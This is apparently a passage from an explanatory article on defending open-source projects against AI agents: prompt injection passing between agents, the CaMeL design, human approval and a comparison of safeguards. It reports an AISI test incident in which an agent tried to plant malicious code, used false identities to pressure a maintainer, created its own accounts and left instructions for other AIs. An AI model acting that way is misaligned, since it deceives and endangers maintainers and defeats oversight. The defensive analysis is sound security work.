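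The division is hard to maintain because text moves between agents. Meta's rule applies to a single session, but in the attack on OpenAI's own workflow, one run of Codex could write to an instruction file that a second, more privileged run then obeyed. Someone who checked each run separately might have concluded that both followed the rule. The release agent is safe from strangers only if the project also treats everything the public agent writes, including summaries and saved files, as outside text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre likewise notes that an attacker who compromises one agent can reach others that trust it.

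Some useful jobs also need all three properties. An agent that merges strangers' contributions has to read them and change the project's code. Meta acknowledges that some popular uses will not fit the rule, particularly background processes in which asking a person would be disruptive or ineffective. It is researching whether other models could supervise such agents, but supervision by a model would bring back the uncertainty the rule is meant to avoid.

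CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, divides the decisions within a single agent among separate components. David C describes their paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Suppose the photo library's maintainers ask the agent to label each new issue as a bug, a question or a request. A planning model sees only the maintainers' request and turns it into a short program that reads each issue, obtains one of the three labels and applies it. A different model, with no tools, reads the issue and supplies the label. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against fixed rules before any tool acts on it.

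A stranger could still get the wrong label applied but could not add a step to the program, because the planning model wrote the whole program without access to the stranger's text. The protection doesn't depend on either model detecting an attack.

This works well when someone can plan the job in advance. It suits labelling much better than fixing a fault described in an issue, because an agent often has to read the report and examine the code before it can decide what to do next. It also can't guarantee that the information is true. If the task is to summarise a proposed change, a misleading description can produce a misleading summary without altering the plan. Restrictions of this kind can also reduce how much the agent gets done. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the one defence that stopped every forgery more than halved the agent's useful work.

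### Keeping a person's approval

The remaining approach lets an agent do most of a job but requires a person's approval for any step with serious consequences. Meta requires this when an agent needs all three properties, and the NCSC recommends human oversight for higher-risk activity. Rojas reports that GitHub lets whoever creates an agentic workflow require review before any job that writes to the project.

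Approval takes time, and people may start to give it automatically. Meta says its rule can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. Agents make this worse because they produce so much work to review. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* notes that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review their actions.

Maintainers may review agents' actions better if they are asked to approve fewer of them. Suppose a project's agents take 300 actions a week. Spending one minute on each approval would take a maintainer five hours, and a minute is too short to notice much. If only the ten actions that are merges or releases needed approval, the maintainer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in an hour and 40 minutes. The other 290 actions would go ahead without approval, so the agents' permissions must be narrow enough to make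 them harmless.

OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer what a proposed action would change and where any data would go, because the name of a familiar service reveals very little about either. Where possible, the reviewer should get this information from software outside the agent, because an agent misled by a forged record can sincerely recommend a malicious change.

According to OpenAI's guide, review by a second model is useful for spotting ambiguity and recommending human review, but it should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically. Publishing a release is surely such an action for most projects.

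Training, limits on permissions and human approval work best together. Training reduces the number of injections that succeed, and limits on permissions reduce the damage from those that do. Human approval is most valuable where the damage would be hard to reverse. An agent that can only label issues doesn't need approval. An agent that publishes releases should need it even if its model has an excellent record, because good test scores and a clean history can't rule out a successful injection in the future.

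### When nobody has misled the agent

In the incidents so far, the harm has come from text written by strangers. An agent can also do something its operator never wanted while trying to complete its assigned task, and removing every malicious issue from its input would not prevent that. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the hypothetical example of an agent that must keep a system running and turns off security updates to avoid restarts.

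A more serious case occurred in July 2026 during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had given the agent a difficult hacking challenge and internet access, and had switched off the developer's filters against cyberattacks, so the conditions differed from ordinary use. Mistakes in some of the tasks also led agents to believe they could not succeed by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some runs where this did not apply. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere, or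 how far the agent believed the exercise was fictional. The incident is good evidence that agents can behave this way without an outsider's instructions, but it does not show how often agents that maintain software would do so.

The two problems can also occur together. During the same tests, an agent left instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and follow them. A project that received such text would face an ordinary prompt injection, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

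### Safeguards that cover both problems

Some safeguards work whatever the reason for an agent's behaviour, while others only keep a stranger from influencing it.

| Safeguard | Stranger misleads the agent | Agent misbehaves by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, unless the agent obtains other accounts |
| A person's approval of merges and releases | Helps if the person checks the change itself | Helps, but the agent may try to deceive the reviewer |
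| Network access blocked by default | Closes many ways to send data out | Closes many ways to reach outsiders |
| Activity logs and a way to stop the agent | Help to contain an attack | Help to contain the behaviour |
| A delay before users install new releases | Gives people time to notice | Gives people time to notice |
| Limits on who can start the agent | Keep many attackers out | No effect |
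| Ignoring instruction files from outsiders | Closes one route | No effect |
| Training against injected instructions | Reduces successful attacks | No direct effect |

Only some of the configurations Meta's rule allows protect against both manipulation by strangers and the agent's own errors. An agent without access to sensitive systems can do little harm to them, whatever the cause. But the rule also allows an agent to change production systems without approval as long as the agent reads only trusted text, which protects against manipulation but not errors. Meta says the rule does not address agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. A project that follows the rule should therefore still require approval before a release agent publishes anything, however carefully the project filters what the agent reads.

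CaMeL has a similar gap. Its fixed rules would still apply to an agent that misbehaved by itself, but the planning model could write a harmful program that broke none of them.

AISI's account also shows the limits of the broader safeguards. Restricting credentials would not have been enough, because the agent created its own accounts. Network restrictions could have prevented that, but a list of approved sites that included all of GitHub would still have let the agent reach the project. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the test runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. AISI is adding monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

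OpenAI points out that ending an agent's task may not cancel a token that another service has already issued, and that cancelling a token doesn't stop work in progress. At Cline, one token still worked eight days after the vulnerable agent had been removed. An organisation whose agents can publish software therefore needs to practise both stopping agents and cancelling tokens.

A project that receives a malicious change often can't tell whether it came from a criminal, a misled agent or an agent misbehaving by itself, but the same precautions apply to all three. Maintainers can test outside code on machines without secrets and judge the change by what it does. AISI warns that in several cases the outcome depended more on human vigilance than on any technical barrier. Projects can reduce that dependence by requiring approval from more than one established maintainer, since an agent can create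 new supporters far more easily than it can persuade people who know the code.
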